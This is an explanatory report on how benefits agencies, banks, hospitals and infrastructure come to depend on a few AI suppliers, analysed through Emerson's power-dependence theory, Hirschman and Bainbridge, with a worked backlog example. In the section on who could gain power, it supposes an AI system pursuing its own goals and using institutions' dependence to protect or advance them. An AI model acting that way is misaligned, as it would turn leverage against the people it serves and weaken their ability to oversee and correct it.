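# Dependence on AI in essential institutions: how it becomes concentrated and when it turns into domination

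## Essential institutions and their use of AI

An essential institution is a body whose failure would quickly harm a whole population. Benefits agencies, banks, hospitals, courts, armies and power grids all qualify. The main criterion is how quickly the harm follows. A city can do without its museums for a month, but if card payments and bank transfers stop for two days, shops struggle to sell food and wages arrive late.

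Since the early 2020s, these institutions have been handing parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), software that can read a claim, draft a letter, interpret a scan or carry out a series of steps on a computer. Few build it from scratch, so they use a supplier, meaning a company that provides an AI model or the computing it runs on. An institution that can no longer do its job without the software is vulnerable to anyone who can withhold it. How vulnerable it is depends on the kind of need it has developed, and ordinary language does not clearly distinguish these kinds.

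### Reliance, dependence and concentrated dependence

Reliance is regular use of something to get work done, whether or not the user could replace it. A cook who uses a food processor every evening relies on it, even though the cook could use a knife if it broke.

Dependence is reliance on something important that would be costly or slow to replace. A household with a single boiler depends on it in January because, if it breaks, the house will be cold by nightfall and a new one will take a week to arrive.

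Concentrated dependence means that many institutions depend on the same few suppliers, models or controllers. For example, every shop in a market town, including the pharmacy and the petrol station, might take cards through one company's terminals. Each owner made a sensible choice, but when that company's network fails, nobody in town can buy anything without cash.

Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of dependence. A hospital might use AI transcription at every appointment and rely on it without depending on it, if its doctors could go back to typing notes tomorrow. A grid operator might consult a forecasting model only twice a day and still be unable to balance the grid without it. Most of the available data are counts of AI systems, which measure reliance but don't show what would happen if the systems stopped.

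### Three stages of use

It also matters how much of the work the AI does. Take a benefits agency that handles disability claims.

1. *AI advises staff.* A caseworker reads the claim, asks the system for a summary of the medical file or for the relevant rule, and decides.
2. *AI does the work under review.* The system reads the file, works out the award and drafts the letter. The caseworker checks the draft and signs it.
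3. *AI runs the function and staff handle exceptions.* Claims go in and payments come out. Staff see only the cases that the system flags or that claimants appeal.

A single institution usually has functions at several points along this line. The distinction between work that people review and functions that AI runs is also less clear in practice than on paper, since a caseworker who signs two hundred drafts a day reviews them in name only. Official data record the formal arrangement, so they probably understate how far some functions have moved toward being run by AI.

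### The supply chain

Several layers of companies stand between the caseworker and the physical machinery. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) describes five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. Gambacorta and Shreeti are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. A later BIS bulletin uses essentially the same layers.

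The AI supply chain starts with specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units, which perform thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing. Model developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use that computing and very large collections of text, images and other data to train foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt to many tasks. Application companies then build a model into a product that institutions use for a particular job, such as a note-taker for doctors.

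It is not always obvious which company's AI model an institution relies on. British civil servants use a tool named Consult to sort the public's responses to government consultations. The government built the tool itself, but it runs on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, as Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes. Sometimes the institution's contract is with a different company from the one that made the model. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

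A stoppage at one layer can disable everything above it, including products whose buyers have never heard of the company at fault. The dependence is also circular. Data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications, and *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), points out that the operators of those services are adopting AI themselves. A power failure could then take down a system that the power company needs to restore supply.

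### Who could gain power

Three parties could turn an institution's dependence to their own advantage.

An institution's AI supplier sets the price and terms of use, and it can alter the model or withdraw access.

A government can gain power by ordering an AI supplier under its jurisdiction to cut off a customer or change the service. It can also run the AI itself, which gives the officials who control the system power over every court, agency and citizen that needs it.

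The AI system is the third candidate, and the most disputed. It would hold power in its own right only if it pursued goals of its own and could use the institution's need for it to protect or advance them. Whether it would do so turns on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match those of the people it affects. Central bankers now treat this as a practical matter. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee wrote that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling" AI agents, both singly and in groups. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software along the way.)

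*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that law should treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on what such systems already do with little human involvement, such as screening job applicants, deciding loan applications and executing trades, so the argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. These uses are good evidence of influence, but a loan model can affect thousands of lives without having any aim beyond those its owner gave it, and in that case the power is still the owner's. The stronger claim, that a system's own goals matter, needs separate evidence.

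The three can also overlap, as when a government pressures a supplier. Each is worrying because it could lead to domination, political philosophers' term for depending on a relationship in which the other party can use its power over you at will, whether or not it ever does.

### Public administration and health

The United States has the most detailed official record of AI use. Federal agencies must list their "use cases", each of which is one application of AI to one purpose, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes the combined list. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

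The list's growth rate is less certain. GovExec reports a 105% rise from 1,757 entries in 2024. Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130, and the two also disagree on how many agencies reported (56 versus 41). Part of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites a NASA spokeswoman as saying that the agency had changed its reporting, with no major change in actual use. Excluding NASA, the list still grew by about 1,000 entries.

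Most of these uses are at an early stage. Brookings found that nearly 60% of those for which agencies gave a status were pilots or had not yet begun. General chatbots, which advise staff, are the most widely deployed. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees.

The entries that could belong to a later stage are those that agencies label "high-impact", where the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action with serious consequences. Agencies gave this label to 445 uses, about 12% of the list, including some not yet in operation. The label covers reviewed work as well as functions that AI runs, so 445 is not a count of uses at the third stage. If agencies classified honestly, any consequential function that AI runs should be among the 445. But agencies decided that a further 110 uses that looked high-impact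 were not, often on the ground that the AI's output was not the principal basis. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the list for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow". More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

Outside companies helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave development details. In-house teams handled about half of the projects still in development. Wirtschafter's report suggests two possible explanations. Newer projects may draw on growing internal skill, or agencies may be able to build a prototype alone but need a contractor to deploy it. Under the second explanation, agencies would need outside help more just as a system begins to have real effects.

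The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and a benefits system, provides the clearest examples of the particular jobs AI does. Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*, reports that 215 of the department's 367 AI uses are high-impact. One tool listens to medical appointments and writes the clinical notes. Another fills in memoranda on veterans' exposure to toxic substances, which claims staff then review and complete. It had helped with more than 181,000 forms and, by the department's estimate, saved 54,581 working hours, or about 18 minutes per form. The department puts the tool's accuracy at 98.12%. If that rate applies to whole forms, staff had roughly 3,400 faulty forms to catch.

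Australian departments publish statements on their use of AI, and these mostly rule out the third stage. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* reproduces the industry department's commitment not to let AI make decisions that affect people "without human oversight". APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* records a similar commitment by the immigration and border department in 2026, but the same statement lists SmartGate, the automated passport gates at airports. These gates pass most travellers and send the rest to an officer, which comes close to the third stage on one narrow task. Such commitments can change. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* shows that the veterans' department rewrote its statement in February 2026, keeping claim decisions with trained staff but dropping a promise that staff would check everything from a chat tool named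 CLIKChat.

### Finance

British regulators have asked more directly than anyone else how much freedom institutions give to AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), drew answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full set of questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Some 86% of firms used AI, against 75% in 2024, although the regulators warn that the two samples differ. Among the 105, 80% had deployed agents, with these degrees of freedom:

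| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | AI advises |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | AI works under review |
| Act within preset rules | 46% | Between review and running the function |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | AI runs the function |

A firm can appear in several rows. The 46% is hard to interpret because an agent that follows preset rules may do something as minor as routing emails, with or without human review. The last row represents about two firms.

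That 2% doesn't show a trend when set beside the 2% from the Bank's previous survey, because it is a share of firms and the earlier figure is a share of AI uses. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of AI uses in 2024 involved fully autonomous decisions.

Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated most important to their business, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own. Firms can therefore come to depend on an outside system they poorly understand, even while a person still makes every decision.

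Evidence from elsewhere is similar but more limited. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved beyond pilots. The Bank of England has 2,000 agents across 5,800 staff and expects to have 5,000 agents, its technology chief said in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. We can't tell from the number of agents what they may do unsupervised.

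### Defence and infrastructure

The public evidence on defence and intelligence is much weaker. The American inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. The Pentagon's $200 million contracts with AI companies, which Privacy International mentions, show that it is buying AI, and the Venezuelan operation shows that it has used a commercial model in combat planning or support. Neither shows which stage the Pentagon has reached. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) asserts that systems which act without human oversight, or which supply the primary basis for federal decisions, "are being rapidly embedded" across government, defence and infrastructure. This is an advocacy group's claim, and it treats two different stages as one. For civilian agencies, the inventory supports the claim of rapid growth but provides little evidence that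 AI is acting alone.

Pendleton and colleagues write that AI "is becoming essential" to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. This is expert judgement, not based on a count like the federal list or the British survey. Even a low count would not be reassuring, they explain, because a failed control system at a utility can cut off power or water, whereas a model that fails at a bank may send someone a needless fraud alert.

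### Where the third stage is still a forecast

Most consequential decisions are not yet left to AI, although some writers predict that they will be. At most 9% of the British firms used agents, or expected to within the following year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The American and Australian records contain no clear case of a benefits agency that leaves awards to AI and uses staff only for exceptions. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is "expected" to displace human labour in infrastructure gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in.

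*The Mills Review*, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The timing of this shift is less certain than its direction. The reviewer had set out to ask about 2030, but during the review developers released more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the reviewer concluded that "the ground shifted as we worked".

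## How dependence gives one party power over another

An agency may already be unable to refuse its AI supplier anything important, even if its caseworkers still sign every decision. The supplier's power depends on how much each side would lose if the relationship ended. Social scientists developed the theory of such relationships long before governments bought AI, using cases as different as children at play and the foreign trade of Nazi Germany.

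### Emerson's equations

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship rather than a trait of a person or company, and that it comes from dependence. Someone who dominates one acquaintance may defer to another, so we learn little from hearing that a company has power unless we know over whom.

One party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants something the other can help it get, which Emerson calls its "motivational investment", and falls as that thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. The money and time needed to switch also matter, so a rival AI system that would take a year to install does little to reduce an agency's dependence on the one it has.

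Let A be an AI supplier and B a benefits agency. Write $D_{BA}$ for the agency's dependence on the supplier, and $P_{AB}$ for the supplier's power over the agency, which Emerson defines as the amount of resistance from the agency that the supplier could overcome. His premise is that these two are equal. The same holds in the other direction, since the supplier wants the agency's fees:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

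$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

The supplier's power advantage is the difference between the two powers:

$$P_{AB} - P_{BA} = D_{BA} - D_{AB}$$

If the result is positive, the agency needs the supplier more than the supplier needs the agency.

Emerson warned that these equations don't support numerical calculation. He wrote that dependence is "directly proportional" to how much a party wants something and "inversely proportional" to its availability elsewhere, but added that how the two combine is an empirical question and that his proposition specifies only the directions. If a rival supplier goes bankrupt, we can conclude that the agency has become more dependent, other things being equal, but not by how much. The subtraction has a similar problem because the theory has no common unit for what each side would lose, which is payments to claimants for the agency and revenue for the supplier.

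Power in this sense is a potential, so a supplier may have a great deal of it without ever having demanded something that the agency would rather refuse. Only such a demand makes the power visible. In Emerson's account, power can also extend beyond the subject of the relationship. He wrote that someone who depends on another person for love and respect might follow that person into crime. By the same reasoning, an agency that needs a supplier to process claims might give way on an unrelated matter, such as its support for a new regulation.

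Two parties can also have equal power over each other and still each have a lot of it. This may be true of a defence ministry that can't operate without a supplier that earns half its income from the ministry. Emerson suggested that in such cases the relationship itself might control both parties. Taxpayers might object to that arrangement even though power is balanced between the two.

The balance of power between two parties can shift without either doing anything to the other. Emerson asks the reader to imagine two children who are each other's only playmate and who take turns choosing the game. A third child moves in nearby and befriends only one of them. The child with two playmates now depends less on the old friend, and Emerson predicts that it will slowly come to dominate that friend, perhaps without either of them understanding why. An AI supplier's early customers are in a similar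 position to the child left with one playmate. A supplier with five clients would work hard to keep each one, but once it has five thousand, an agency that was among the first five has much less influence over it, even under the same contract.

Emerson reported two experiments on groups whose results matched the directions predicted by the premise that power equals dependence. Members conformed more when they cared more about the group and less when other groups would accept them. But these experiments tested groups' influence over their members, which is very different from a contract between a state and a company.

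One objection from bargaining is that a supplier's power limits the total it can extract, and a high price may already account for much of that total. If the supplier already charges the most the agency would pay before leaving, any further demand should drive the agency away unless the supplier offers a discount in exchange. This doesn't refute Emerson, who was describing what a party could obtain. But before concluding that a supplier could both charge a monopoly price and gain political influence, an observer has to check whether the agency would tolerate both.

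### Four ways to restore the balance, and one way to live without it

Emerson thought that lopsided relationships were unstable because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and the weaker party then looks for relief. He calls the changes that move a relationship towards balance "balancing operations", and there are exactly four kinds because each side's dependence has two ingredients.

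1. *The weaker party wants less.* The dominated child loses interest in playing together. For a benefits agency, the legislature might simplify the rules so that fewer claims need a system that can read medical files.
2. *The weaker party finds other sources.* The child makes new friends. The agency signs a second supplier, keeps enough trained staff, or runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing can use it.
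3. *The stronger party comes to want more from the relationship.* The weaker party usually achieves this by giving the other money or status, and Emerson notes that prestige is attractive because it costs the giver little. An agency might let a supplier present it as a model customer.
4. *The stronger party loses its alternatives.* The weaker parties join together and deal with it as one, as workers do in a trade union. Agencies might negotiate a single contract so that the supplier can't play them off against each other.

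The agency becomes less dependent on the supplier if it wants less of the service or finds other sources. Giving the supplier status or forming a coalition makes the supplier more dependent on the agency, which offers much narrower protection. A supplier that values the agency as a model customer will hesitate to threaten it, but the agency is no safer if the supplier goes bankrupt, its data centre burns down or a government orders it to stop the service.

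Emerson left open which operation would occur in a given case. Essential institutions have less choice among them than most parties. A benefits agency can't stop caring whether people receive their benefits, so it can reduce its dependence only slightly by wanting less. Agencies could also form a coalition. Fifty agencies that would all stop functioning without the same supplier are together a very large customer, but they can't credibly threaten to leave together until they have another supplier to use.

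A coalition can still restrict what a strong party does with its power. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the lecturer's side. Emerson calls power limited in this way "authority". Legislators do something similar when they let a company keep a dominant position but forbid certain contract terms.

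A weaker party can also respond by changing its own values, so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this cost reduction and treats it separately from the four balancing operations because it need not change the dependence. Suppose a supplier asks a benefits agency for permission to train its models on claimants' medical letters. Officials object at first, but after some months they decide their privacy rules were too cautious, rewrite them and agree. They no longer feel any strain, but they are in no better position to refuse if the supplier asks for more the following year.

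Cost reduction makes power harder to detect. An agency that has learned to like its supplier's terms would answer a satisfaction survey the same way as one that liked them from the start. But cost reduction isn't always a sign of submission. Emerson also found it in balanced relationships, and his examples include factories that become more efficient to lower their costs. A record of what the agency wanted before the supplier made its demand would be better evidence of the supplier's power.

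### Trade as a source of influence

The economist Albert Hirschman made a related argument about states seventeen years before Emerson's article. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) distinguished two ways trade can make a country more powerful. Under the "supply effect", trade brings in goods the country needs for war, such as oil and metals. Under the "influence effect", other countries come to need the trade, so the country can influence them through its ability to interrupt it. The economist Barry Eichengreen describes how a dominant state could arrange its trade so that disruption would hurt its partners more than itself (*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*).

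Hirschman had watched Germany do this in south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgarian goods made up less than 2% of German imports. The same shipments were thus vital to one country and minor to the other. (The book also contained a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is, a forerunner of the index that competition authorities now use.)

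Hirschman argued that how hard a country would find it to give up a trading relationship depended on how much it gained from the trade, how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade stopped, and how strong the domestic groups with a stake in it were. The third factor adds to Emerson's account, which treated each party as a single actor. Bulgarian exporters who sold to Germany had a reason to oppose any policy that offended Berlin, whether or not the policy was good for Bulgaria as a whole. Within an institution, the managers who introduced an AI system, the contractors who maintain it and the staff who have built their skills around it may likewise resist giving it up, even if the institution would gain from doing so.

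Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper by the Harvard economist David Yang and Ernest Liu of Princeton, who modeled how much power a country could gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. If they are right, a country's power depends less on the size of its economy than on what it sells and how easily buyers could replace it. Size can be a poor guide to the power of AI companies too. A small firm that owns the only software able to read an agency's old files may have more power over that agency than a trillion-dollar company whose product the agency could replace tomorrow.

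Hirschman later came to think that his early work had made dependence look too permanent. In *Beyond asymmetry*, first published in 1978, Hirschman (2009) argued that unequal dependence also produces unequal attention. The stronger country has many partners and other worries, while the weaker one thinks about the relationship constantly and works hard to escape its dependence. This is a reason for some optimism about AI, because a government that assigns a capable team to reducing its dependence on one supplier may make progress before the supplier notices. But this only works if the weaker party feels its dependence, and an agency that has adjusted its values to suit the supplier may never look for a way out.

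The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea of adjustment in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by separating two kinds of exposure that people often confuse. Sensitivity is the harm a disruption does before the affected party changes its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adapted as best it can. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil are equally sensitive to a sudden price rise, all else being equal. But if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable.

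Keohane and Nye considered vulnerability the more important source of power, because a threat loses its force once the other side can adapt. Their argument is persuasive for most trade but needs qualification for essential institutions, where great harm can occur before any adaptation takes effect. A hospital that can replace its AI within a week is hardly vulnerable in their sense, but some patients might die during that week.

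### An invented example: a benefits agency loses its AI

In this invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims a week and processes them with an AI system from one supplier. Without the system, staff can process 20,000 a week, and a replacement would take 12 weeks to install. One Monday the agency suffers a cut-off, meaning that the supplier or a government withdraws its access to the system.

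Each week, 80,000 claims go unprocessed. If we assume that claims keep arriving at the same rate and that the replacement works fully from its first day, the backlog when it arrives is:

(weekly claims − claims staff can process) × weeks to replace the system

That comes to 80,000 × 12 = 960,000 claims. The agency could reduce this number by preparing a substitute, by keeping more staff able to do the work, or by doing both:

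| Preparation | Unprocessed each week | Weeks without AI | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 12 | 960,000 |
| Substitute ready in one week | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |
| Staff able to process 60,000 a week | 40,000 | 12 | 480,000 |
| Both | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |

The two preparations reduce different kinds of exposure. Extra staff reduce the agency's sensitivity because they halve the harm from the first day, and they continue to limit it for as long as the system is missing. A quick substitute doesn't help claimants in the first week, but it almost eliminates the agency's vulnerability.

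The size of the backlog understates the value of replacing the AI quickly, because the people in it also wait longer as the weeks pass. The total time that claims spend in the backlog before the replacement starts is half the final backlog multiplied by the number of weeks. Twelve weeks without AI produce 5.76 million claim-weeks of waiting, and one week produces 40,000. Replacing the AI in one week instead of 12 therefore cuts the waiting by a factor of 144. Tripling the number of claims staff can process, from 20,000 to 60,000 a week, only halves the waiting.

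The harm continues after the new system starts. If the agency can then process 120,000 claims a week, 20,000 more than it receives, clearing a backlog of 960,000 would take another 48 weeks. An agency with no spare capacity would never clear it.

These results favour the substitute, but they depend on it working. A second system that nobody has tried on real claims might take far longer than a week to bring into service, and it might run on the same cloud as the one that failed. Staff who process claims every day are a more certain fallback because their ability to do the work has already been tested.

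The supplier would lose much less if the relationship ended. Suppose the agency pays £26 million a year, or £500,000 a week, to a supplier with annual revenue of £13 billion. The agency then provides 0.2% of the supplier's revenue. If the agency leaves and the supplier takes 12 weeks to find another buyer for the same computing, the supplier loses £6 million. If other customers are already waiting, it may find a buyer within a week and lose £500,000. Each side's exit cost is what it loses by leaving the relationship, including the time it takes to find a substitute. The agency would have nearly a million unpaid claimants, while the supplier would have a loss that its shareholders might not notice. These losses have no common unit, but the supplier could clearly leave more easily.

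This could change if the agency supplied 40% of the company's revenue, because its departure might then force the company to close offices. The company's other customers may matter even more. If they saw the cut-off, feared they would be next and took away 5% of the company's revenue, it would lose £650 million a year, 25 times the agency's fee. A supplier with many dependent customers therefore has a strong reason not to be seen abandoning one of them. It has less reason to avoid a gradual price rise, which is unlikely to start a panic.

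The agency may also have leverage that doesn't appear in the contract. Leverage is the ability to influence another party by withholding something it needs or harming its interests. The agency belongs to a government, which can fine a company within its jurisdiction, change the law or cancel other contracts. A supplier that wants to stay on good terms with that government depends on it for much more than one agency's fees. A foreign supplier with few staff or assets in the country has less to fear, so two governments with identical contracts can have very different leverage.

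### Britain tries to estimate what it would lose

These quantities are hard to work out for a real country such as Britain. In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that US companies provide most frontier model capabilities. On 31 March Chi Onwurah (2026), who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ask him what AI capability Britain had and what "minimum capability" he thought it needed. Asking about a minimum amounts to asking how much dependence is acceptable, because when a country decides what it must be able to do for itself, it also decides what it is willing to get from others.

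In his reply of 15 April, Narayan (2026) described investments in computing and young AI companies but named no minimum. He also wrote that the Government Digital Service had set up a team to gather data on where public services depend on different types of technology supplier. So the government was still collecting the information it would need to tell which agencies resembled the invented one.

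The question became more urgent after a US order in June led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide until 1 July. The University of Surrey describes the episode as unprecedented. Onwurah told the Commons on 9 July that the episode had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). She called on the government to define technological sovereignty and identify the country's key dependencies.

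She and Narayan disagree about the remedy. Narayan set out a "ladder of strategic leverage" at a hearing on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Britain would first secure enough of the inputs it can't make, then buy from more suppliers, and finally build its own technology in selected areas such as chip design and AI for drug discovery. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, summed up the last step as "become indispensable".

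Narayan said he had negotiated for 100,000 graphics processing units to be in Britain. Chips already in the country can keep running for a while if later shipments stop, but their presence doesn't guarantee control. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) points out that access to computing power on British soil could still depend on decisions made outside the country.

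Buying from several suppliers is an example of the search for other sources that Emerson described. Besides British chip companies, Narayan named Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova as possible alternatives to Nvidia. All three are American, as is Nvidia. Competition among the four could win Britain a better price or faster delivery, but a single US export rule could stop shipments from all of them.

Building chips or models at home can give Britain another source of them, and if foreign companies come to need British ones, those companies depend on Britain in turn.

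*Science diplomacy* (2026), a report by Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, pointed out shortcomings in the government's view that Britain can be sovereign without owning all the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Onwurah said that leverage "may not be sufficient" and that without its own capabilities Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners".

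Which side is right depends on what might cause a cut-off. Leverage can deter a government that weighs its own losses and believes that Britain would retaliate. It is much less useful against a hasty order or one that a foreign government considers vital to its security. The June order applied to foreigners everywhere, so whatever leverage Britain had at the time didn't win it an exemption. That is only one case, and Narayan was describing leverage that Britain would build over the next five years. He also argued against making everything at home, because a country that gives up the best foreign models for weaker domestic ones may be less secure, particularly in defence. Domestic capability protects against a cut-off whatever its cause, but Britain would have to accept the disadvantages even when there was no cut-off.

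Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) reports that by August the Cabinet Office had told the business and science department to assess urgently what would happen if British consumers and businesses lost access to frontier models. Officials expected to finish within weeks. Lumenova AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, was summarising a Financial Times report.

The economic part of the review examined what British firms would lose if they had to wait even a few weeks for a new model that foreign competitors were already using. The security part considered whether foreign users of such a model could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone fixed them. In both cases, much of the harm comes from others having the model while Britain doesn't. Emerson's two ingredients don't capture this well, since Britain's need for a model would grow simply because a rival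 had got it.

Losing the newest model is also much milder than losing AI altogether. A benefits agency could probably continue with last year's model, and its backlog might not grow. But a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model might be in serious trouble within days. An estimate based on a few weeks' delay would therefore be a poor guide to what would happen to an agency that lost every model from its supplier. The review also reportedly covers consumers and businesses, and doesn't explicitly include public bodies.

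Both parts of the review, as Lumenova AI describes them, concern only Britain's losses. In Emerson's terms, they would help to estimate Britain's dependence on American suppliers and the US government. A strategy of leverage also requires subtracting that from their dependence on Britain, which is how much they would lose if Britain took its business elsewhere or withheld something they needed.

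## How an institution loses the ability to work without AI

A benefits agency that could once process all its claims by hand may now be able to process only a fifth of them that way. Such an agency has lost its fallback, a tested way to keep a function going when the AI is unavailable. Institutions usually lose a fallback gradually, without managers deciding to give it up. Managers run a pilot that saves money, budget pressure or competition leads them to use the AI more widely, and they redesign procedures around it. Then experienced staff leave, juniors stop learning the work, and eventually the remaining staff can neither check the AI's output nor take over from it. Each decision can be sensible at the time, but it also makes the next one easier.

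### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The idea is older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who operate industrial plants and aircraft with automatic controls. Engineers automated such work partly because they thought operators were unreliable, but the operators still had to do whatever the engineers could not automate. That usually included watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

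Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both controlling a process by hand and monitoring the system that controls it. Operators who rarely control the process by hand become slower and clumsier at it, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Monitoring is also hard, because even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look plausible.

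Bainbridge also noticed that the damage takes time to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors never would have. A plant could therefore run well for years on skills that nobody was learning. She recommended regular practice at manual control or training on simulators. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

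Her argument applies only partly to offices. A caseworker can usually take a day over a doubtful claim, while a plant operator may have only minutes to react. But caseworkers would have to take over thousands of claims at once, rather than a single plant.

### From a pilot to wider use

The early gains from AI can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

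An institution has lost almost nothing while its old way of working still runs alongside the new one. It can stop using the AI, as one American endoscopy unit did. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how the unit tried a system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. After three months, doctors had found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 40.1% of examinations with the AI and 41.8% without it. The unit did not continue with the system.

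Pilot programs are much less informative about what an institution might lose later. They typically compare staff who have AI with staff who don't, and seldom take the AI away afterwards to test the first group again. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the same gap in AI research as a whole. Usage data cover millions of conversations but record only what people produce with AI. Experiments test what people can do without AI, but on at most about a thousand participants.

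Staff can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI on their own large projects, yet believed it had made them faster, as Rohde (2026) recounts in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to measure performance instead of asking staff about it. The best time to record what staff can do unaided is before they start using AI, because a year later there may be nobody left whose skills are unaffected by it.

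Rohde, whose paper synthesizes other research and contains no new data, explains why managers expand a pilot even when they know little about its long-term effects. Wages are among the most visible costs on a balance sheet, and investors reward quick savings more reliably than they reward training or spare capacity. Companies also compare themselves with one another, and governments that see AI as a contest between nations find caution politically damaging. Managers may also see plausible output and infer that they no longer need the human ability that used to produce it, a mistake Rohde calls "capability masking."

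A benefits agency has no commercial rivals, but its finance ministry can put much the same pressure on it by cutting the AI pilot's savings from next year's budget. Claimants may wait less, and taxpayers may pay less for the service. The agency still has its experienced staff and old procedures, so it could return to working without AI. But it would first have to ask for the money back, before anything had visibly gone wrong.

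### New procedures and fewer people

An institution can lose the ability to work without AI even if every employee still knows how to do the work. An office that adds AI to an old procedure gets only part of the benefit. To get the rest, an agency might redesign the claim form so that the AI can read it directly, let the payment software accept awards straight from the AI, merge its regional offices and stop updating the caseworkers' manual. Claims then move faster and cost less to process. But if the AI stops, a caseworker who remembers how to judge a claim no longer has a usable form, a current manual or a colleague nearby to ask.

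*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on a small scale. The researchers asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep diaries. The participants put tasks off, settled for worse writing and underestimated how long things would take. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help, which they had come to see as an imposition, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. The researchers interpret these difficulties as signs that people had rebuilt their routines around AI, not as proof that they had lost skills.

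We can't tell from this study how common such problems are. The researchers chose people who depended on AI, six of the ten were students, and nobody measured the quality of the participants' work. All ten also knew the AI would be back within days, so they could easily postpone things, which is harder for a benefits agency with payments to make.

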